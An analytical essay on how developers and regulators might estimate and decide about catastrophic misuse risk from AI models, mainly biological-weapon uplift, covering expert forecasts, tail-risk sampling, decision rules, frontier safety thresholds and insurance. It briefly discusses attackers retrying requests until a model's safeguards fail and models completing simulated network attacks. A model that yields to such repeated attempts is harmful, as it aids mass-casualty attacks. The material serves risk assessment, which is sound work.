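When analysts can't estimate a probability from records or models, they ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes what it calls the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. In the study, published in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI could do, and with various safeguards.

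| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts thus believed safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They also expected to have time, because most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025.

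Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 should therefore have risen to 1.5%. But an early pass may mean either that dangerous capabilities arrived sooner than the experts expected or that the test measures less of what an attacker needs than they assumed. The trial by Hong and colleagues favours the second interpretation, at least for novices, because participants with access to o3 were no more likely to complete the laboratory tasks. A forecast that depends on a test result can be wrong if the forecaster misunderstands what the test measures.

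In connection with that trial, Parry and colleagues asked a different panel of 77 forecasters a similar question about outbreaks, including accidental releases, that cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so even the middle half of the panel covered a 200-fold range. The matching medians also support Righetti's 0.15% less than they seem to, because his figure excludes accidents and states.

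Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning that AI had not helped the novices, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and people can converge on a wrong number. They still considered laboratory skill relevant. Their median forecast would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, and 1.3% if half of all participants succeeded.

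The trial was also a rare chance to check the forecasters' accuracy. Virologists had predicted that 30% of novices would succeed without AI and 40% with it, while the superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The 15 forecasters who did best on questions about the trial had a lower median forecast for the outbreak, 0.18% at first and 0.10% afterwards. This is only a weak reason to prefer the lower forecasts, because predicting how novices do in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting terrorism. Given the size of the groups, the differences between them could also be due to chance.

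### The Lugar survey after twenty years

The forecasts in an older survey can now be compared with what happened. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported their estimates for the next five and ten years. The table gives the ten-year estimates, along with the chance that the event in question would not occur in that decade if the mean estimate were right.

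| Attack within ten years | Median | Mean | Chance of none at the mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% | 71% |
| Major biological attack | 20% | 32.6% | 67% |
| Major chemical attack | 15% | 30.5% | 70% |
| Radiological attack on a city | 40% | 39.8% | 60% |

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) re-examined the survey, noted that none of these attacks had happened since 2005, and concluded that the experts had predicted poorly. That seems too harsh for most of the answers, because even at the mean estimates, a decade without an attack was more likely than not for every type of attack. The paper also applies the five-year forecasts to four successive periods, which is a stricter test. At the mean five-year forecast of 19.7% for a biological attack, the chance of twenty years without one is still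 42%. This test also assumes that a forecast made for 2005 to 2010 was meant to hold until 2025.

The record does refute the most extreme answers, such as those of the four experts who put the ten-year chance of a biological attack at 97% or more. It also counts against the group's view of the combined risk from all types of attack. Lugar suggested that this risk was as high as 70% over ten years, which leaves a 30% chance of no attack. A forecaster who had said 7% would have given that outcome a 93% chance. A decade without an attack therefore favours the lower forecast by a factor of about three, which is far from enough to settle a tenfold disagreement. Forecasts below 1% are much harder to test than these forecasts of tens of per cent.

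The review of the survey seems to contain a calculation error. In one table, Booker and colleagues give an 82% chance of a decade without chemical attacks, and the same chance for radiological attacks. The averages and Poisson formula they use give 74% for chemical attacks and 67% for radiological attacks.

The stronger criticisms of the survey concern how it was conducted and used. Lugar and his staff chose experts they knew, and he warned that the result was not a scientific poll. Security experts may overstate threats, since people who worry about them are more likely to enter the field. An unusually large number of answers fell between 50% and 59%. Many of these were probably exactly 50%, which people often say when they have no idea. Yet of 119 documents that cite the survey, 105 used or repeated its results without rejecting the method. Only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied,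 although the answers on nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0% to 100%.

### The case against using the numbers

Some critics conclude that such probabilities should not guide policy at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to extrapolate from past events, which requires a suitable reference class, and human extinction caused by AI has none. The second is to deduce the probability from a trustworthy theory, such as the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Without either, a forecast is a guess, and the forecaster can support it only with their track record.

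They then argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their answers differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Underestimates can bring much larger penalties. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has an incentive to choose a number near the top of the plausible range.

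The thought experiment overstates how hard exaggeration is to detect, because almost all of its events are common. A test of only rare events would reveal exaggeration much faster. If someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. Organisers of forecasting tournaments could write such questions. Success on them would still not prove that the forecaster understands bioterrorism, so the reference class problem remains.

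Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. Restricting the release of open models burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast, and a government owes them reasons as well as a number. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the high end of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was at least a hundred times the low end of superforecasters' estimates, even after months of debate. Neither group relied on quantitative models. A government would struggle to justify a burdensome restriction by choosing one of those numbers.

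This argument may apply less to misuse, because biological attacks have at least partial reference classes, such as past plots and natural epidemics, and researchers can test some of the steps in an attack. The essay also limits its conclusion to public policy and accepts that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. A release decision falls between the two, because a company makes it but most of the people who would die in an epidemic are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Those people have as good a claim to an explanation from the company as citizens have to one from their government.

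In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) criticise four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The earliest had no comparison group that used only the internet. Studies by RAND and OpenAI, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" but did not fully describe its method. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor. None examined how better information affects the later steps of an attack, which require materials, equipment and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues conclude that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk and that claims about future models were often speculative.

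The criticism of the methods still applies, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was one response to it. The conclusion about risk is less reliable now, because it rests on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. A study with 45 participants that finds no significant effect also can't exclude a moderate one. The review shows that nobody had measured a large effect by 2024, which is weaker than evidence that the effect was small.

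### What follows if no number is reliable

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a choice implies a probability even if nobody states it. A developer acts as though the expected harm is smaller than the benefit if it releases a model, and larger if it withholds it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. As with AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing else.

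The same reply applies to the sceptics' own recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in this claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist, but they may still be badly inadequate if the risk is high.

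Decisions often need only the right order of magnitude, but surveys don't reliably provide even that. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, the middle half of the forecasts from Parry and colleagues' panel implies between 125 and 25,000 expected deaths a year. Some choices would be the same at both ends of that range. For the others, giving the developer only the median of 0.3% makes the evidence look more precise than it is, and showing all the forecasts is more useful.

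In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that subjective judgement may be the best evidence available on catastrophic risks from AI, since there is so little data. But he notes that analysts can ask experts for something other than a probability, and he recommends additional tools for expressing uncertainty. These methods avoid false precision, though a developer still has to turn the experts' answers into a release decision.

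### Measuring the tail of a model's outputs

The chance that a model gives a harmful answer is one small probability in the chain that can be measured fairly well. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply the next time. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester who simply repeats the request would need about 100,000 answers to see ten failures.

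Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 conference paper, use importance sampling instead. They create an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers far more often, and draw their samples from that. To correct for the change, importance sampling multiplies each harmful answer by a weight:

> weight = probability of the answer under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

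The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the real model would fail. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the real model. Among 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that about 500 samples are enough for probabilities of this size, and that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

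Rates this low matter because of the scale of use. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000 harmful answers. A persistent attacker can also repeat a request, and 10,000 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that tested each dangerous request a hundred times would most likely see no failures and could wrongly conclude that the safeguard was complete. However, the method's estimate leaves out any kind of harmful answer that the real model occasionally produces but the unsafe version never does.

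Importance sampling can estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer, but not the chance that such an answer leads to mass death. It works because a tester can draw as many answers as needed and calculate how likely each one is under both versions of the model. Nobody can repeat real events with more determined terrorists and then correct for the difference. A developer might therefore know the probability of a harmful answer to within a factor of two, but the probability that it leads to mass death only to within a factor of a thousand. The product of the two would be about as uncertain as the second. The first estimate is still useful for comparing safeguards, because the second probability cancels out as long as attackers have no equally good alternative to the model.

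### Scenarios and underwriters

All these methods assume that someone has thought of the event. *Dark Speculation* argues that the deeper problem with advanced AI is that nobody has thought of many possible catastrophes, and that analysts tend to treat the worst event on record as the worst possible. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined. It proposes a permanent cycle for moving events out of the last group. One team writes detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results.

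The proposal addresses a real weakness. The Castle Bravo designers erred because they left out a reaction, and more precise values for the reactions they included would not have helped. A scenario team might find such omissions, including kinds of cyberattack that Murray and colleagues' nine models leave out. Keeping the two teams apart also makes sense, because each added detail often makes a scenario more convincing even though it makes it less probable, and people who have spent weeks on a story are likely to find it plausible.

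The precedent that *Dark Speculation* relies on supports its plan for estimating losses but not its plan for estimating probabilities. Under a US programme for terrorism insurance, the government gives insurers a detailed scenario, such as a radioactive bomb in the centre of Atlanta, and asks how much they would lose. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover. In the paper's example, the government does not ask how likely the bomb is. Underwriters usually learn such rates from past claims, and there are no claims for an AI-enabled epidemic, so their probabilities would be expert judgements with the same weaknesses as those in the surveys.

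Adding up the scenarios' probabilities can also give a total that is too low or too high. If a team writes 20 scenarios that don't overlap and underwriters give each a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the total is 1 in 5,000, which is a minimum because it leaves out everything the team failed to imagine. If the scenarios do overlap, the same catastrophe counts more than once and the total is too high. *Dark Speculation* argues from a mathematical model that repeating the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on observed history alone. The claim about completeness is plausible, but calibration is harder to establish because it requires comparing the underwriters' probabilities with what happens, which again takes centuries for events this rare.

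The process would probably be most useful for estimating severity. A developer could ask epidemiologists, hospital planners and insurers to work through the same outbreak separately, then check whether their estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of two or a hundred. It could also have two underwriting teams assess the same scenarios independently. If their probability estimates differed a thousandfold, the developer would know not to rely on either.

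## Decision rules that rely less on the average

A developer who doesn't trust any estimate of expected harm still has to decide whether to release a model. Other decision rules need less information than the average does, but each leaves something out, and how much that matters usually depends on the tail of the harm distribution.

### Exceedance limits

An exceedance limit caps the yearly probability of an event above a stated size. For example, it might allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an event that causes more than 100 deaths. To apply the limit, an analyst needs to estimate only that probability, not the mean or the ceiling, so the rule still works when the tail exponent α is below 1.

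However, the limit treats all events above the stated size the same. A 1 in 1,000 chance of about 100 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 million deaths both just meet it, although the first means 0.1 expected deaths a year and the second 100,000. With a Pareto tail that just meets the limit, the chance of more than 100 million deaths is 1 in a million billion at α = 2, but 1 in a million at α = 0.5. A single limit can therefore be enough for a thin tail but not for a heavy one.

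Setting several limits solves this problem. Each limit in the next table applies to a death toll a hundred times larger than the one before and allows a hundredth of the probability. The last column gives the maximum expected deaths from events between one limit and the next, assuming no event kills more than 8 billion people.

| Deaths exceeded | Highest allowed chance per year | Most expected deaths per year |
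|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 99 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

Together, these limits keep expected deaths from events that kill more than 100 people below about 380 a year, whatever the shape of the tail. But the analyst now has to show that the chance of 100 million deaths is below 1 in 100 million, which is impossible to establish from any record. The limits may also be impossible to meet, because Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI help, 0.15%, is already 15 times the limit for 10,000 deaths. A developer would have to set limits on the probability that a model adds instead of on the total.

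*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends grading harms in bands, such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100, and leaving a margin of safety below any limit. For tests of uplift, it suggests checking whether either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit. The choice matters a lot in small studies. If the limit were a doubling of novices' success, the models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would pass on the central estimate of 0.79 but fail on the upper end of 2.62. If the interval overlaps the limit, Raman and colleagues would run a larger study.

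A limit also has to cover all releases together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development, and calls this his "Faust parameter". *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

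### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. It is more informative than the quantile, the level of harm at which the worst 1% begins. In the earlier example with two kinds of misuse, the quantile for the worst 1% of years is 10,000, which does not reflect the rare event. The expected shortfall is about 10 million, because the rare event causes 100 million harms and occurs in a tenth of those years.

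For a Pareto distribution, the formula for the mean of events above a given size becomes

> expected shortfall = quantile × α/(α − 1)

The table applies this to the worst 1% of events, with a smallest size of 1 and no ceiling.

| α | Quantile | Expected shortfall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 724 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | infinite |

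Expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is. A ceiling makes it finite, but then it depends on the ceiling just as the mean does. At α = 0.5, raising the ceiling from 50 million to 5 billion raises the expected shortfall from 1.4 million to 14 million.

In both cases the expected shortfall is a hundred times the mean, because almost all the harm comes from the worst 1% of events. A developer would therefore rank safeguards in the same order by expected shortfall as by expected harm. The rule is more useful for moderately heavy tails, where ordinary events make up much of the average and a developer may want to give the worst events extra weight.

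### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, the developer asks how likely a catastrophe would have to be for its expected cost to equal the benefits of release:

> break-even probability = yearly benefit ÷ cost of the catastrophe

Suppose a model would bring benefits of $50 billion a year but could help someone start an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. At $10 million per death, the epidemic would cost $25 trillion. The break-even point is $50 billion divided by $25 trillion, so the expected harm exceeds the benefits if the model adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an epidemic.

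The developer no longer needs an exact probability and only has to judge whether it is above or below 0.2%. Righetti's scenario with substantial AI help adds about 0.9 percentage points, which is well above that threshold. If the developer instead uses the average uplift across tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, the increase is about 0.02 points, which is well below it. The release decision therefore depends on which estimate is closer to the truth for the developer's model.

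A safeguard is easier to justify than withholding the model. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and removes half the added risk pays for itself once the model adds 0.008 points of risk. Both estimates are above that level, so the developer should adopt the safeguard. The disagreement only affects whether to release the model with the safeguard in place.

The calculation still requires a figure for severity:

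| Deaths in the epidemic | Break-even probability per year |
|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 2.5 million | 0.2% |
| 10 million | 0.05% |
| 100 million | 0.005% |

When the size of a catastrophe is uncertain, break-even analysis should use the mean. The four tails fitted to Righetti's interval for deaths gave means between 2.7 million and 29 million. The break-even probability is 0.19% for the lowest mean and 0.017% for the highest. At the highest mean, raising the probability of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points would slightly outweigh $50 billion in benefits. Break-even analysis therefore still requires an estimate of a catastrophe's average size, although it does not require stating the probability.

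### Precautionary rules

Precautionary rules don't use probabilities. Under the strictest version, maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In a paper on US federal agencies for the Institute for Law and AI, Phillips-Robins describes a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would have to reject the drug.

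Maximin also cannot distinguish between options that have the same worst outcome. Phillips-Robins points out that no policy eliminates the possibility of a disastrous pandemic, and that there are often catastrophic risks on both sides. Research on new pathogens could cause a pandemic or help to stop one. If harm has a heavy tail with a ceiling, the ceiling is the worst outcome of every option that leaves some chance of reaching it. Maximin would therefore rank a release no higher for having a safeguard that made the largest attacks a thousand times rarer.

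The usual remedy is to consider only plausible catastrophes. Phillips-Robins objects that choosing what counts as plausible brings probabilities back, and that the decision-maker might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because judging that a probability is above 1 in a million takes much less information than calculating an average. But the objection does show that a precautionary rule needs a stated threshold before anyone can apply it consistently.

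Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, yet they identify those risks partly by likelihood. Their advice on capabilities is easier to use. When reliable estimates aren't available, they would set thresholds well below the dangerous level, for example halfway to the skill of a human expert. They consider this margin especially important for models with public weights, because a developer can't withdraw those after release. However, the margin would also lead to restrictions on some harmless models.

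### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A decision-maker could also ignore outcomes whose probability is below some cut-off. The argument for a cut-off is that relying on expected value alone can lead to what Phillips-Robins calls fanaticism. Suppose a programme to reduce air pollution is almost certain to save several thousand lives, while a research project has a minute chance of preventing human extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the research project has the higher expected value however small its chance of success. In the extreme case, someone could block any action merely by suggesting that it might end the world.

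Ignoring a chosen fraction of the largest events makes the mean finite for any tail exponent, but the mean then depends on the fraction, which is an arbitrary choice, just as a ceiling on event size is. At α = 0.5 and a smallest event size of 1, ignoring the largest 1 in 1,000 events gives a mean of about 1,000, while ignoring the largest 1 in 10,000 gives about 10,000.

Phillips-Robins also explains why fanaticism is hard to reject. Most people would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would presumably also accept a very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people, and so on. If each step cuts the chance by a thousandth of a per cent of its previous value, then after about 1.4 million steps the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in a million. Someone who rejects this final gamble has to reject at least one of the steps, even though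 each looked like an improvement.

The result also depends on how an analyst divides up the risk. If a thousand separate attack scenarios each have a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million, a cut-off of 1 in a million would remove all of them, although together they have a chance of about 1 in 2,000. A developer could make a risk disappear from the analysis by describing the scenarios in more detail or assessing each day separately. A fair rule would have to apply the cut-off to the combined probability of all the ways a type of catastrophe could happen.

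The published estimates for misuse are well above a cut-off of 1 in a million. Righetti's estimate with AI help is about 1% a year, and even his baseline of 0.15% is 1,500 times the cut-off. A cut-off could matter for the far tail, though. In Righetti's AI scenario, the chance of an epidemic with more than 100 million deaths is between about 5 and 170 in a million per year, depending on the shape of the tail. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, would exclude such epidemics under some tail assumptions but not others.

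### Numbers supported by reasons

Phillips-Robins would keep cost-benefit analysis but not rely on it alone. He proposes that US agencies quantify catastrophic risks as far as possible, including heavy tails and uncertainty about important parameters. If the result depends on a very low probability of an enormous cost or benefit, the agency should also give a plausible qualitative argument for the policy. He expects this requirement to make officials think more carefully and consult outside experts, and to improve scrutiny by Congress and the public.

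Part of his case is that extraordinary claims deserve less credence. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be believable, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. In some models of how people should update their beliefs, the expected benefit even falls as the claimed benefit rises.

Whether a larger claim raises or lowers the expected number of lives saved depends on how fast credibility falls as the claim grows. If the chance that a policy really saves N lives shrinks as 1/N², the expected number saved shrinks as 1/N. If the chance shrinks only as 1/√N, the expected number grows as √N. Claims about pandemics deserve less of this kind of scepticism than claims about a local environmental clean-up, because pandemics have already killed tens of millions of people.

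The proposal includes no rule for cases where the numbers and the qualitative argument support different decisions. Its main benefit for a release decision is that it opens the assumptions to criticism. A developer would have to explain which attackers the model helps, which obstacles it removes and why a safeguard would stop those attackers. Virologists and security experts could check that explanation even if nobody could check the final probability.

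### Imposing a risk on other people

All the rules so far compare sizes and probabilities but don't account for who bears the risk. Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump across a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse, whereas a company that releases a dangerous AI model has asked almost none of the people it puts at risk. Häggström is writing about AI systems that seize control from humans, but the objection about consent also applies to misuse.

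He calls for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He does not require everyone to consent. Each patient can refuse a medical treatment, but if each person could veto a technology that affects the whole world, no such technology could go ahead. Until voters have given that consent, he wants developers to have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

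Häggström is also cautious about expected values. A 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He would give that figure serious weight, but he is not prepared to say that it alone makes an action wrong, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh very small probabilities of very large harms.

The objection is strongest when a developer receives much of the benefit and strangers bear most of the harm. In the break-even example, an added probability of 0.2% means 5,000 expected deaths a year, or an extra risk of 1 in 1.6 million for each person in the world. Many people would accept a risk that small for a useful product, but a person who gains nothing from the model has no reason to, and benefits to others don't compensate them. Withholding a model can also harm people, for example if it would have helped to develop a medicine. Democratic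 consent would give the decision to someone other than the company that profits from the release, but it would not remove the conflict between the people harmed by releasing the model and those harmed by withholding it.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

Laws and company policies mostly state how large a harm has to be, but not how likely it may be. Anterola and colleagues give the same definition of catastrophic risk for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the most capable AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) collects the definitions in twelve companies' safety policies. The table combines examples from both sources.

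| Law or company | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
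| Google DeepMind | "Additional expected harm at severe scale", with no figure |

The thresholds for deaths and money imply about $20 million per casualty in the two laws, $10 million per death for xAI and roughly $100 million per casualty for OpenAI. Each threshold also has the weakness of a single exceedance limit, because it doesn't distinguish between harms above it. Under the laws, 80 million deaths are treated the same as 51.

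The wording in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is the only one in the table that refers to expected harm, but it is unclear whether "severe scale" describes the average harm or the harm if the event happens. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 2.5 million deaths is 2,500 expected deaths, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that is severe. Stelling and colleagues found that the company did not define severe harm.

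Stelling and colleagues report that none of the twelve companies stated what probability of harm it would tolerate at a given severity, or documented how it decides what risk to accept. They argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when the company loosens it. The companies also set no measurable standards for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users bypass them.

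Companies instead use capability thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed it in May 2025, and kept that assessment for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The upper threshold concerns help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and Anthropic judged that neither of the April models had crossed it.

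The wording of these thresholds leaves a lot of room for judgement. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in the Opus 4.7 system card that many models already give "significant help" with novel weapons if the phrase is read literally. It argued that this reading doesn't match the risk the policy is meant to address and said it would probably revise the text. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" level for biology although it had no definitive evidence. In practice, this is a precautionary rule under which a model is treated as reaching the threshold if the developer can't rule out the capability.

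Crossing a threshold usually changes the terms of release instead of preventing it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at "Critical", its highest level for cybersecurity, and said it required stronger safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released another model at this level to a small group of vetted customers. Security researchers had used that model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The same ability could help attackers, so the decision depended mainly on who would have access.

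These policies are changing. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review at each stage from training to public release. OpenAI says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. A safety case could include a tolerated probability, but a company can also write the case entirely in terms of capabilities and safeguards.

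The laws do little to supply the missing number. According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Anterola and colleagues point out that this penalises developers for breaking their own rules, not for missing a common standard.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks but not for biology

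Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' different thresholds into a common minimum. They begin with expected harm, and estimate how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add under different terms of release:

| Terms of release | Added cyber harm per year |
|---|---:|
| Public weights | $136 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $68 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39 billion |
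| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage threshold in SB 53. The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while the estimates add up a year of mostly small crimes. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce the harm to about 1.5% of its level with public access. The estimate for public access stays above $1 billion even if global cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year rather than their central figure of $500 billion. The estimate for vetted customers is much less certain because it depends on assumptions about how often criminals get past the checks.

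The calculation also has no heavy tail. Each kind of attack has a fixed loss per success, at most $10 billion, so the calculation can't produce a trillion-dollar loss. Adding a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such a loss would increase expected harm by $1 billion. This would hardly change the result for public access, but would raise the figure for vetted customers from $0.32 billion to $1.32 billion and reverse the conclusion.

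Anterola and colleagues eventually propose a threshold that does not depend on these dollar figures. A model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and its developer would have to add safeguards once the model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model before 2026 had done so. In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview succeeded six times. The test fixes the amount of computation because models get further with more of it.

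The proposal tries to avoid basing a decision on one lucky run by requiring the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. This doesn't work, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. After one success in ten attempts, for example, it is about 0.25%. The rule can also miss a model with a true success rate of 5%, which would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time. Requiring more attempts would reduce missed cases, and setting the threshold above zero would prevent a single success from deciding the outcome.

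Anterola and colleagues do not propose a working threshold for biology. There is no existing test that covers the whole attack, is still difficult for current models and has the support of independent researchers. Anthropic's trials came closest to covering the whole process. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance.

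Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in success exceeded a set level, such as a doubling, and the increase came mainly from the stages that now stop most attackers.

Under this rule, more uncertainty makes safeguards more likely. For example, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.42 is below a limit of 2, but its 90th percentile, about 2.1, would exceed it. This precaution is reasonable, but the rule ignores the starting probability and the death toll, so doubling a chance of 1 in a billion would count the same as doubling a chance of 1 in 100.

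### Insurance as a test

Insurers must price rare losses, and they lose money if they get the price wrong. A premium must cover the expected loss, the insurer's costs and a return on the capital it holds for bad years. When losses are independent and thin-tailed, pooling policies reduces the capital needed for each one. The total loss from 10,000 policies fluctuates about 100 times as much as the loss from one, so each policy needs about a hundredth of the reserve it would need if insured alone.

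Heavy tails weaken this effect and can reverse it. With n policies, each producing one Pareto loss a year, the principle of a single big jump gives an approximate reserve for all but the worst 1 in 1,000 years:

> reserve per policy ≈ m × 1,000^(1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

Here m is the smallest loss. When the mean is finite, this is the reserve needed on top of expected losses. In the table, m is 1 and losses have no ceiling.

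| α | 1 policy | 100 policies | 10,000 policies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 100 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |

At α = 1.5, pooling still helps, though less than with thin tails. At α = 1 it makes no difference, and at α = 0.5 each additional policy increases the reserve needed for every other policy, because a larger pool is more likely to include an enormous loss. A ceiling on losses makes pooling helpful again, but only once the pool is large enough to expect several losses at the ceiling. At α = 0.5 with a ceiling of 5 billion, one loss in 71,000 reaches the ceiling, so the pool would need hundreds of thousands of independent policies.

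Losses from AI may not be independent either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many policyholders at once. If 1,000 policyholders each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, an insurer that can pay about 21 claims will survive about 999 years in 1,000. If they all depend on the same model and fail together, the insurer has to be able to pay 1,000 claims to be as safe.

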